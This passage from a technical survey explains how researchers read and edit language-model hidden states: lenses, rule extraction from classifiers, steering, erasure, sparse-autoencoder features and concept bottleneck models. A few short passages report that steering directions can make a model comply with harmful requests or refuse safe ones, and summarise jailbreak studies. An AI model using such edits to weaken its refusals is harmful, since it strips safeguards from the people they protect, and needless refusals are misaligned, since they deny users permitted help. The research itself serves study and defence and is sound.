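Here "norm" rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the final layer does. This assumption holds reasonably well in late layers but poorly in early ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens is biased towards some tokens and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

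The Jacobian lens corrects for the layers in between. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small change to the hidden state at token $t$. The remaining layers carry the change forward, and the final hidden states shift at that token and at later ones. For a small enough change, the shift is roughly the change multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian. The matrix differs from text to text, so the researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

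$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The top words are those the hidden state tends to make the model output, immediately or later in the text. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The tuned lens also learns a map for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

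Researchers also tested whether the model uses the directions that the Jacobian lens finds. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model named it. Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

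However, the lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also misses much of what a hidden state contains. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt hidden states from small sets of lens directions, they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. A rule built from lens words therefore leaves out any part of the computation that the lens doesn't capture.

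### Building the rule

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of six binary tasks: spam, sentiment, formality, movie reviews, toxicity and sarcasm. J-Miner runs each classifier over a set of texts (2,400 for most tasks), applies the lens at every token in layers 14 to 23 (the last layer), and keeps the top three words each time. It then discards very short fragments, words from the prompt, and words that name the task or a label, such as "toxic".

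Each remaining word becomes a signal with the value 1 if the word surfaced anywhere in the text's hidden states and 0 if it didn't. J-Miner drops signals that are active on fewer than 3% of texts and ranks the others by

$$\Delta(v) = \bigl|\,P(v \text{ active} \mid \text{label } 1) - P(v \text{ active} \mid \text{label } 0)\,\bigr|$$

The labels here are the classifier's own predictions. Suppose "hate" is active on 70% of the texts that the classifier labels toxic and on 10% of the others, so $\Delta$ is 0.6. The rule "toxic if 'hate' is active" then matches the classifier on 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, an average of 80%. In general, for any one signal, the best rule has an average match rate of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Delta$ across the two groups, so ranking signals by $\Delta$ finds the best single signal on these texts.

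The ranking scores each signal alone, so it could miss signals that help only in combination. This made little difference for pairs, as the top two signals matched 81.1% of the classifier's labels on held-out texts, compared with 82.1% for pairs that the researchers chose by searching all combinations.

J-Miner keeps the top $K$ signals and fits one of two kinds of rule to the classifier's predictions. A Boolean rule combines up to five signals with AND, OR and NOT. A scorecard adds up weights:

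$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j c_j, \qquad \text{label} = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if signal $j$ is active, $w_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is the score when no signal is active. Logistic regression sets the weights, and the same rule then applies to every new text.

One of the test inputs for sentiment was "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". Three of the signals active on it were "bad", "worse" and "amazing", although only "bad" appears in the text. "Amazing" surfaced at "soooo", perhaps because people often stretch the word when they praise something. Its weight is positive, but the negative weights of "bad" and "worse" were stronger:

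$$z = b + \underbrace{w_{\text{amazing}}}_{>0} + \underbrace{w_{\text{bad}}}_{<0} + \underbrace{w_{\text{worse}}}_{<0} + \cdots = -2.255$$

The score is below zero, so the rule outputs "negative", as the classifier did. The Boolean rule also outputs "negative", because it can output "positive" only when "bad" and "worse" are both inactive.

### How many labels the rules reproduce

The table gives fidelity on held-out texts, in percent. The word columns show results from the same procedure using words that appear in the text instead of internal signals. The majority column shows the fidelity of always choosing the classifier's most common label.

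| Task | Majority | 1 word | 1 signal | 16 words | 16 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0 | 73.3 | 95.0 | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 72.8 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 95.3 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 47.2 | 77.8 | 61.0 | 90.5 |
| Movie reviews | 52.2 | 63.5 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 89.5 |
| Sentiment | 56.2 | 50.0 | 69.8 | 62.3 | 84.3 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 53.6 | 60.8 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 88.8 |

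On average, one internal signal reproduces more of the classifier's labels than 16 literal words do, but results vary widely by task. One signal is nearly enough for spam. On sarcasm, one signal barely beats always guessing the most common label, and even 64 signals reproduce only 82.8% of the labels. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset with more than two labels, 16 signals did little better than 16 words (66.0% versus 65.3%).

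The choice of signals matters, since median fidelity was 20.6 points lower on average with 16 signals in random order instead of ranked order. The results also extend beyond one small model. Across six classifiers from four model families, on four of the tasks, the signals outperformed literal words in every case, by 11.5 to 35.5 points.

The choice of lens matters much less for fidelity. On the same four tasks, 16 signals from the Jacobian lens reached 89.9%, compared with 90.8% for the logit lens and 91.7% for features from sparse autoencoders. The Jacobian lens mainly makes the rules easier to read. Of its 64 selected signals, 63 were complete English words, compared with 24 for the logit lens. The other logit lens signals were fragments like "pekt" or tokens from other scripts, such as Arabic. Rules built on these meaningless names matched the classifier just as often, so high fidelity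 is not evidence that the names are right.

### What a signal's name means

A signal labelled "hate" can activate on text that doesn't contain the word "hate". On average, a signal's label appeared in the text in only 9.8% of activations. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards using only activations where the label was absent, fidelity was 88.6%, almost the same as with all activations. It fell to 63.3% when they used only activations where the label was present.

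These figures rule out simple word matching, but they don't show that the signals represent abstract concepts. If "awful" activates the signal "bad" in a review that doesn't contain the word "bad", a list of synonyms could make the same match. In a Boolean rule, "NOT bad" means only that "bad" didn't reach the top three anywhere, so an inactive signal doesn't imply the opposite of its name.

A signal may also reflect the classifier's verdict instead of the evidence for it. Researchers call a related problem in concept-based models label leakage, where a variable named after a concept carries information about the label instead. J-Miner removes "toxic" and "toxicity" from its candidates, but "hate" could still appear because the model has already classified the comment as toxic. This is plausible because the prompt describes the task before it gives the text, so the model can start classifying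 the comment from its first word.

The evidence from different layers only partly resolves this worry. Rules that used only layer 14 matched 83.0% to 89.0% of the final labels for sentiment, movie reviews and toxicity, while labels read directly from the "Decision:" position at that layer matched only 54.7% to 60.3%. So the signals aren't just a copy of a finished answer at that position, but the hidden states at the text's own tokens may already partly encode the label.

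To check whether the signals point to words that matter, Gao and colleagues took the active signal that contributed most to each text's score and deleted the words where it appeared. This should lower the classifier's margin if the signal's weight was positive and raise it if the weight was negative. The margin moved in the predicted direction 60.9% of the time on average, compared with 48.5% when they deleted the same number of random words. The advantage ranged from 6.7 percentage points on sarcasm to 21.5 on toxicity.

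The effect is real but modest, since the prediction was still wrong about two times in five. The test counts only the direction of the change, so a tiny shift counts as much as one that flips the label. It also covers only 63% of the test texts, because the others had no active signal or failed another requirement, such as leaving more than half the words in place. Deleting words can switch off several signals at once, as it did with "dark" and "shameless", so the test can't show which signals moved the margin.

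### The same labels from different signals

A further experiment by Gao and colleagues gives the strongest reason for caution. They kept the 16 signals and the scorecard for each task but replaced the source of the signals. A separate text model with 33 million parameters predicted from the text which signals would be active, and the unchanged scorecard turned its predictions into a label. The researchers trained one version only to predict the signals and another to match the classifier's labels as well.

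| Source of the 16 signals | Fidelity to the classifier | Accuracy of the signals (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own hidden states | 88.8% | reference |
| Text model trained on the signals | 91.1% | 0.686 |
| Text model trained on signals and verdicts | 93.3% | 0.655 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed signals and false alarms. The version trained on verdicts reproduced the classifier's labels best but its signals worst. It got all 16 signals right on only 17.1% of texts, and got 4.2 wrong on average. The clearest example is sarcasm, where fidelity rose from 75.0% with the classifier's real signals to 89.3% with the text model's, even though F1 was only 0.363.

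Wrong signals can improve fidelity because the errors tend to move the rule's score towards the classifier's verdict. When the text model's signals changed the score, they moved it in that direction 91.0% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the version trained only on signals. On the "twilight" text, it dropped "amazing" and added seven negative signals that the classifier's hidden states hadn't produced. The score fell from −2.255 to −8.782, so the rule supported the label, which was still right, by a wider margin, but some of the reasons for it were invented.

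High fidelity doesn't establish that a rule has captured the classifier's reasons. Sixteen yes-or-no signals have 65,536 possible combinations and the rule has only two outputs, so very different combinations produce the same label. A small text model that used neither the signals nor a rule reached 92.8%, statistically indistinguishable from 93.3% on every task. This result also shows that 16 literal words are a weak baseline because they capture little of the information in the text, which is enough to predict most of the labels.

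The experiment doesn't show that J-Miner's original rules are wrong. Those rules use signals from the classifier's own hidden states, so the signals were at least present when it assigned the label. But fidelity can't show that the classifier used them. J-Miner never removes a signal from the hidden states to see whether the label changes.

Matching the classifier's mistakes is a harder test of a rule than matching its correct labels, because a rule can match a correct label just by being right about the text. Across the six tasks, the classifiers made 281 mistakes on held-out texts. The 16-signal rules reproduced 66.2% of these mistakes, compared with about 90% of the correct labels. Some drop is expected, since many mistakes are probably close calls that would be hard for any approximation to reproduce.

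The rules based on literal words reproduced 50.9% of the classifier's mistakes, so the internal signals capture something specific to the classifier. But fitting the weights to the classifier's predictions added little. When Gao and colleagues fitted the weights on the same signals to the correct labels instead, the rules reproduced 63.7% of the mistakes, seven fewer than with weights fitted to the predictions.

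Two full-sized models can also give similar answers for different reasons. This matters to customers of a commercial model, who might study an open model in its place. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models on yes/no questions about short passages. They measured each model's margin between the two answers, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how the margin changed. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 between the margins but only 0.451 between the effects of removing sentences. When they removed single words instead, the corresponding figures were 0.719 and 0.168.

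Part of this gap arises because two competent models both give high margins to true statements and low margins to false ones, which raises the correlation between their margins. The figures were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose answer was "true", and 0.407 and 0.429 among those whose answer was "false". On questions both models got right, the effects of removing sentences agreed more closely than the margins did. The study is good evidence that overall agreement can mislead, but it doesn't show that models usually agree more on answers than on evidence.

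### Rules tied to neurons

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) instead builds rules from individual neurons. It finds neurons that are more active on one class than on the others, sets a threshold for each, and counts a neuron as "on" when its activation is above that threshold. It combines the on/off patterns in each class into a long rule of ANDs and ORs, then shortens the rule with a decision tree. To interpret a neuron, it masks keywords in the text and checks which ones turn the neuron off when masked.

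On a small model that sorts tweets into four emotions, the rules from the last layer matched human labels 80.58% of the time, and the model matched them 80.59% of the time. These accuracies don't measure fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the model. If the rules and the model made their mistakes on different tweets, they could disagree on nearly 39% of all tweets. The rules are also much longer than J-Miner's, with 114 clauses across the four emotions, and they are hard to translate into keywords. For sadness, the keyword version scored an F1 of only 0.499, although an existing emotion dictionary scored 0.297.

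MechaRule comes closest to the causal test that J-Miner lacks. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) start with rules that separate a model's successes from its failures, using conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3". They then ablate groups of neurons by setting them to average values. They split any group with a large enough effect and repeat until they reach single neurons. Finally, they fit a rule for each neuron that predicts when ablating that neuron changes the outcome.

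In an arithmetic test with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, this search found 135 neurons. For every question the model answered correctly, ablating at least one of these neurons made the answer wrong. For 114 of them, a rule predicted the changes well on held-out questions (a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the smaller Qwen2 model, only 12 of 40 neurons met this threshold.

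As a control, Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the successes and failures before learning the initial rules. Across three models and two tasks, arithmetic and jailbreaking, the number of neurons with a good rule fell from 399 to 124. Grouping the questions by similar hidden states instead of using initial rules gave 342 such neurons, so sensible initial rules helped only moderately.

MechaRule's rules describe when one neuron matters, whereas J-Miner's describe how multiple signals add up to a label. MechaRule's main experiments also involve right and wrong sums and successful jailbreaks rather than labels for texts. Its search can miss neurons. In one comparison on arithmetic, ablating every candidate separately revealed 160 neurons that could turn right answers wrong. The search had found 120 of them, including all 48 with the largest effects, but only 11 of the 168 that could turn wrong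 answers right.

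## Changing the label by editing hidden states

Removing a concept from a hidden state can test whether a classifier depends on that concept. A similar edit can control the classifier, for example to stop an applicant's race from affecting a hiring model's decisions. Control is harder than testing because the edit has to change the right labels and leave everything else unchanged.

### Steering and the margin

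Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction $v$ to the hidden state at some layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it. The later layers then run on $h'$ as usual. The direction can come from a difference in means, a probe or an SAE's decoder.

Let $m(h)$ be the margin that the later layers compute from $h$. For a small push,

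$$m(h + \alpha v) \approx m(h) + \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla m(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla m(h)$ is the rate at which the margin changes with each entry of $h$, so its dot product with $v$ is the change in margin per unit of $v$. Concept activation vectors are used to measure the same quantity. Suppose a comment has a margin of 1.1 and one unit of $v$ lowers it by 0.55. The new margin is $1.1 - 0.55\alpha$, so the label flips from "toxic" to "non-toxic" once $\alpha$ exceeds 2. A comment with a margin of 3.3 and the same gradient would need an $\alpha$ above 6.

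The formula also shows why a flipped label alone is weak evidence that a direction is relevant. Unless $v$ is exactly perpendicular to the gradient, some value of $\alpha$ brings the approximate margin to zero, so almost any direction flips the label if the push is large enough. Relevant directions need smaller pushes, and the gradient direction needs the smallest. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a typical random direction changes the margin about $\sqrt{d}$ times more slowly than the gradient direction, so it needs a push about 64 times larger when $d = 4{,}096$. The approximation is unreliable for pushes that large because the gradient changes along the way.

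### Steering as a shift in log odds

When a model chooses between two labels, the margin is also the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{non-toxic})} = \text{score(toxic)} - \text{score(non-toxic)} = m$$

If steering changes the margin by a fixed amount, the effect on the probability depends on the starting margin. With only two possible labels, lowering the margin by 1.1 takes the probability of "toxic" from 75% to 50% if the margin starts at 1.1, but only from 99.3% to 98.0% if it starts at 5.0.

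Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this into a formula that also covers examples in the prompt:

$$\text{log odds} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\delta}$$

Here $b$ is the starting log odds and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The researchers fit $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to the model's behaviour. In their account, steering changes the model's prior for a concept, and the examples add evidence for that concept.

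They tested the formula by asking Llama-3.1-8B to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would make various statements. The statements came from five personas, such as narcissism, and the prompts included up to 128 examples of answers that matched the persona. The predicted probabilities correlated with the real ones at 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fit. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed before most of its answers matched the persona.

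However, the formula describes averages over many prompts and holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. Steering usually worked in just one or a few layers, and with some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

If steering shifted every text's log odds by the same amount, it would have the same effect as moving the decision threshold, which requires only the label scores. Editing hidden states can do more than that only when it shifts the log odds of some texts more than others.

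### Erasing a direction and clamping a feature

Erasure, which amnesic probing uses to remove a concept, does vary from text to text. If $u$ is the concept direction rescaled to length 1, erasing it is the same as steering along $u$ with $\alpha = -h \cdot u$, so a text that scores near zero on the direction barely changes. Clamping sets the score to a chosen target $t$ instead:

$$h' = h + (t - h \cdot u)\,u$$

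Erasure is clamping with $t = 0$, but zero isn't always neutral. Suppose texts about men score around 4 on a gender direction and texts about women around 10. Erasure then gives every text a score further from the women's average than that of a typical text about a man. Clamping to the midpoint, $t = 7$, puts every text equally far from both averages.

To clamp an SAE feature, one sets its strength $z_f$ to a value $c$, decodes the edited list of features, and adds back the part of $h$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use this procedure. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the edited feature cancels:

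$$h' = \hat h_{\text{edited}} + (h - \hat h) = h + (c - z_f)\,d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the feature's decoder column. Setting $c = 0$ subtracts the feature's contribution from $h$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The ablation tests on ClassifSAE instead edited the reconstruction $\hat h$.

### What a flip proves about the original label

The toy toxicity classifier shows how a successful flip can mislead. Its margin is $2.0 \times \text{insult} + 0.5 \times \text{slang} - 1.0$, and the example comment has insult 0.8 and slang 1.0. Pushing "slang" below −1.2 flips the label to non-toxic. But concept strengths in real comments run from 0 to 1, and the classifier still labels the comment toxic with slang at 0. The flip shows that the classifier is sensitive to slang, but slang didn't decide this comment's label.

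Setting "insult" to 0 also flips the label, and this is much better evidence because real comments can have a value of 0. It shows that the label would have been different without the insult and with everything else unchanged, though removing another concept might also have changed it. If adding "insult" to a polite comment changes its label to toxic, then insults can produce that label, but other comments may be labeled toxic for other reasons.

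As with ablation, the flip may come from other concepts that share the direction or from an abnormal hidden state. A flip is more convincing if the edited hidden state stays within the range seen for real texts and random edits of the same size don't change the label.

Editing hidden states too strongly can damage the model, and the damage is harder to notice in classification than in text generation. Generated text often becomes visibly garbled, but a classifier that compares the scores for "1" and "0" still outputs one of them, even if the model now assigns both a very low probability. One simple safeguard is to check the total probability of the valid labels.

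### Steering multiple-choice answers

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) selects SAE features without naming any concept in advance. It runs a model on a set of questions, records every feature's strength as the model generates its answers, and correlates that strength with whether the answer was right. The main version takes the most positively correlated feature from each layer and adds its decoder column to the hidden state, multiplied by the feature's average strength on correct answers.

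The table gives the results for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over five random seeds. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro test general knowledge. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown".

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2% | 55.5% | 697 | 182 |
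| MMLU-Pro | 30.4% | 30.9% | 51 | 40 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.5% | 62.1% | 801 | 70 |
| BBQ, answerable | 75.4% | 76.5% | 341 | 124 |

Fine-tuning reached 55.8% accuracy on MMLU, almost the same as CorrSteer. But it made 1,108 correct answers wrong while correcting 1,616, so 41% of these changes were for the worse, compared with 21% for CorrSteer. On MMLU-Pro, however, fine-tuning was clearly more accurate, at 35.3%.

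Much of the MMLU gain may come from getting the model to answer in the right format. On one seed, steering raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, but restricting the unsteered model to the letters A to D raised it to 55.4%, about three-quarters of the gain. When Cho and colleagues steered with only the features labelled as semantic, such as medicine and mathematics, accuracy still averaged 55.1%. This suggests the gain doesn't depend on features labelled as formatting, although a label may not describe what its feature does.

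Their controls have a similar problem. Random features gave 6.3% on MMLU, and features selected using shuffled correctness labels gave 6.2%. Both scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though Cho and colleagues call them near chance. The model had probably stopped giving valid answers in most cases, so the controls are better evidence that badly chosen features can break the model than that the chosen features carry relevant knowledge.

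The right strength is also hard to set. In a separate test of free-form answers, steering at the standard strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46.4% to 60.4%, but also raised refusals of safe requests from 2.4% to 21.9%. At twice the strength, refusals of harmful requests fell to 7.5%. The method also amplifies whatever the labels favour. When they favoured biased answers, one gender-bias score rose from 0.177 to 0.922.

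### Controlling bias with concept directions

Hiring decisions test more directly whether editing a named concept changes a label. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a candidate should get an interview, and compared the answers on résumés that differed only in details signalling race or gender, such as the name. In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate kept bias low. When the prompt also described a real company's culture or limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

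Karvonen and Marks then computed race and gender directions by subtracting one group's average hidden state from the other's. They rescaled these directions to account for how much each entry of the hidden state normally varies, and set each hidden state's score along them to the midpoint between the two groups. They computed the directions from a separate synthetic dataset, so the edit had to work on résumés and prompts unlike those used to build it. On the open models they edited, the remaining bias was usually below 1% and always below 2.5%.

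The side effects depended on the model. Scores on MMLU fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8% where the models had initially shown no bias. The choice of target value matters, because in preliminary tests, setting the directions to zero left some models, including Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

One of their experiments also provides evidence about the original decisions. They added membership of an alumni network to anonymised résumés, from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a predominantly White one, such as Georgetown. This changed interview rates, but prestige or region could have explained the change, since a college signals those too. Clamping the race direction, which came from data unrelated to colleges, substantially reduced the difference. This suggests that the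 models were inferring race from the college and using it, although the direction could also carry something else that distinguishes the two groups.

The quality of the direction matters as much as the form of the edit. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) asked eight models which gender a sentence indicated, and scored bias by the typical gap between the probabilities of "female" and "male". They built their direction by giving more weight to sentences with a larger gap and measuring hidden states relative to neutral sentences. Erasing this direction at one layer lowered bias scores from 0.49–0.65 to 0.02–0.37. Erasing a plain difference-in-means direction instead left scores of 0.05–0.60, and overcorrected some sentences while undercorrecting others.

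A lower score in this test isn't always an improvement, because the researchers replaced explicitly gendered words with neutral ones in only half of the dataset. If a sentence clearly describes a woman, a model that no longer answers "female" has lost information it needed for the task.

### Removing a spurious cue

The clearest success involves a classifier with a known flaw. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on short biographies. The researchers trained a classifier on the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

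SHIFT first identifies the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's output, 67 in this case. A person then looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. The researchers set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
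|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy. A gender match of 50% means the classifier's output no longer depends on gender overall. Retraining on the original, completely confounded data produced almost the same accuracy as training on balanced data, presumably because little gender information was left to learn from.

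The improvement is strong evidence because it was measured on texts that separate gender from profession, so it doesn't depend on the feature names being right. But the task has only two labels and a cue that people easily recognise. A person can inspect 67 features by hand, whereas a large classifier may depend on thousands.

Later work tried to reduce the manual effort. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge the features and also improved a biased classifier built on Gemma-2-2B. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ranked features by their weights in a sparse linear classifier. It needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, though a person still picked out the ones related to gender. Removal also depends on the quality of the SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) changed how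 SAEs are trained and got cleaner removal on Pythia-160M than standard training did.

Someone also has to notice the cue first. *UNMASK* (2026) screens for cues using texts that contain the cue but whose correct label isn't the one it suggests. If the cue were female pronouns and the label "nurse", it would compare how often the classifier outputs "nurse" for women in other professions with the rate when the cue is absent. A significantly higher rate for the women suggests that the classifier relies on the cue. This screen needs counterexamples in the data, and SHIFT's training set had none because every woman in it was a nurse.

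### Directions that carry several concepts

Bias control and SHIFT both depend on finding directions that represent the unwanted concept and little else, but many steering directions mix several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a "happiness" direction that made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias that increased age bias. A classifier could have the same problem if, for instance, a direction for insults also represented dialect.

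To split such a direction, Hiramatsu and colleagues match each hidden state from a text that contains the concept to a similar one from a text that doesn't. They subtract one from the other and train a small SAE on the differences. In a direction for unsafe responses, they found components related to refusing requests, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Their experiments involve freely generated text, so whether the method would make edits to labels more precise remains untested.

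Small choices in extracting a direction can also determine whether steering works. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B's responses towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. They could steer 74.5% of the fears using hidden states from one formatting token near the end of the prompt, but only 10.3% using the token two positions later. For moods, the later token worked better (99.0% compared with 72.5%). Steering may therefore fail because of a poor choice of token, even if the model does use the concept.

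### The dispute over SAE features

SAE features did worse than several simple baselines on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, and prompting did best. SAEs had seemed to offer a way around mixed directions, since each feature should represent one concept. In AxBench, a model has to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its response. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0.

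Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the features' labels were partly to blame. Wu and colleagues used labels written by a language model, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They discarded features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches from each site. With these features, Gemma-2 9B scored close to the benchmark's LoRA baseline, which trains a small set of extra weights. It matched that baseline on several sites, but prompting still scored higher.

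This shows that some SAE features can steer well, but not that a typical one does. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one setting for all of them. The LoRA score is not directly comparable either, because it was measured on the original benchmark's concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on those concepts, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

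A feature's label may fit the texts that activate it and still not describe what steering with it does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active when the model mentions being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity included a disclaimer that it is an AI. Going by the label, steering toward the feature should add disclaimers, but a strong push in that direction reduced the share to 0%. At half that strength, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those responses were fully coherent. Steering away from a similarly labeled feature in Gemma-2-2B produced a clearer switch, with the model speaking as a collective "we".

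These are a few selected cases, and the researchers found no further coherent switches in a planned check of 50 features in Qwen. Suppressing any one of three features didn't disrupt unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe, but suppressing all three together filled some responses with placeholder text. This happened in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed in random directions that distorted the hidden state by a similar amount.

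All three studies in this dispute evaluate freely generated text, so none of them measures how well SAE features control labels. A classifier doesn't need to write fluently or work a concept into a recipe. SHIFT's results show that removing features can work well for labels, even if adding them is a poor way to control writing. The problem with feature names still applies, because if steering with a feature called "insult" flips a classifier's label, the name may describe the texts that activate the feature rather than why the label changed.

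### Classifiers built from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search for concepts in hidden states by making the classifier compute them explicitly. One part of the model turns the text into a short list of concept strengths $c$, and another computes the label from that list alone:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; c \;\rightarrow\; \hat y$$

The toy toxicity classifier works this way. If it labels a friendly joke "toxic" because it wrongly classifies the joke as an insult, a moderator can set "insult" to 0, and the label becomes "non-toxic". Here, the effect follows directly from the formula.

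CB-LLMs, introduced in 2025, train individual neurons to match scores for named concepts, then use those neurons to classify the text. *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents CLARITY, which selects a short passage of the text before scoring concepts. It converts that passage into concept strengths between 0 and 1 and predicts the label from them. A user can test a concept by setting its strength to 0 or 1 and seeing how the label's probability changes.

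The loss in accuracy is small. The table compares how three classifiers built on BERT models of the same size perform on news topics, encyclopedia categories, and restaurant and business reviews.

| Classifier | AG News | DBpedia | CEBaB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 91.0% | 99.4% | 78.9% | 96.2% |
| CB-LLM | 90.0% | 99.3% | 76.5% | 95.0% |
| CLARITY | 90.8% | 99.4% | 79.1% | 96.2% |

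CLARITY can also take up to 3.5 times as long to train. Its larger versions are more accurate, but the passages they select vary more from one training run to the next.

High accuracy can also be a warning sign, because a concept's strength, a number between 0 and 1, may encode information about more than that concept. For example, a model could learn to output 0.80 for an ordinary insult and 0.85 for a sarcastic one, and the final classifier could use the difference. Correcting the "insult" variable would then also change the information about sarcasm. In the extreme case, called label leakage, the strengths encode the label itself and so don't explain it.

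CLARITY can have this problem because its training objective rewards accurate labels, short passages, and sparse and distinct concepts, but doesn't compare the concepts with any that people have defined. The concepts therefore have to be named after training. On restaurant reviews, one concept had a strength of about 0.87 whichever aspect of the restaurant was being reviewed. Bailleux and colleagues suggest that it captures general sentiment, which is close to what the model has to predict.

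CLARITY has an optional connection that passes the original hidden states directly to the final classifier. With it switched on, someone could correct every concept and still get the old label, because the classifier can also use information outside the concepts.

Even a bottleneck model with no leaks can explain only its own labels. An organisation that already uses another classifier would have to replace it, and the new model's concepts wouldn't show why the old one assigned its labels.

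### Control through text

People can also try to change a label by editing the prompt or the text, which requires no access to hidden states. Prompting beat SAE steering on AxBench. However, Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias stopped working when they added realistic details, while their edit to the hidden states still worked. Changing a prompt also doesn't directly show which part of the model's computation changed.

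*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) presents ConceptX, which steers a model by changing words in the input rather than hidden states. ConceptX first picks out the words that carry most of the meaning, leaving aside function words such as "the". It then removes different combinations of these words, or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms, and measures how much the meaning of the model's response changes. A word scores high if responses stay closer to the original when it is present. To steer the model, ConceptX deletes or replaces the highest-scoring word.

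In one test of free-form responses, this lowered the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers out of Mistral-7B from 46.3% to 24.2%. A prompt reminding the model to behave safely did slightly better, at 22.3%, as did asking GPT-4o mini which word to remove, at 23.3%.

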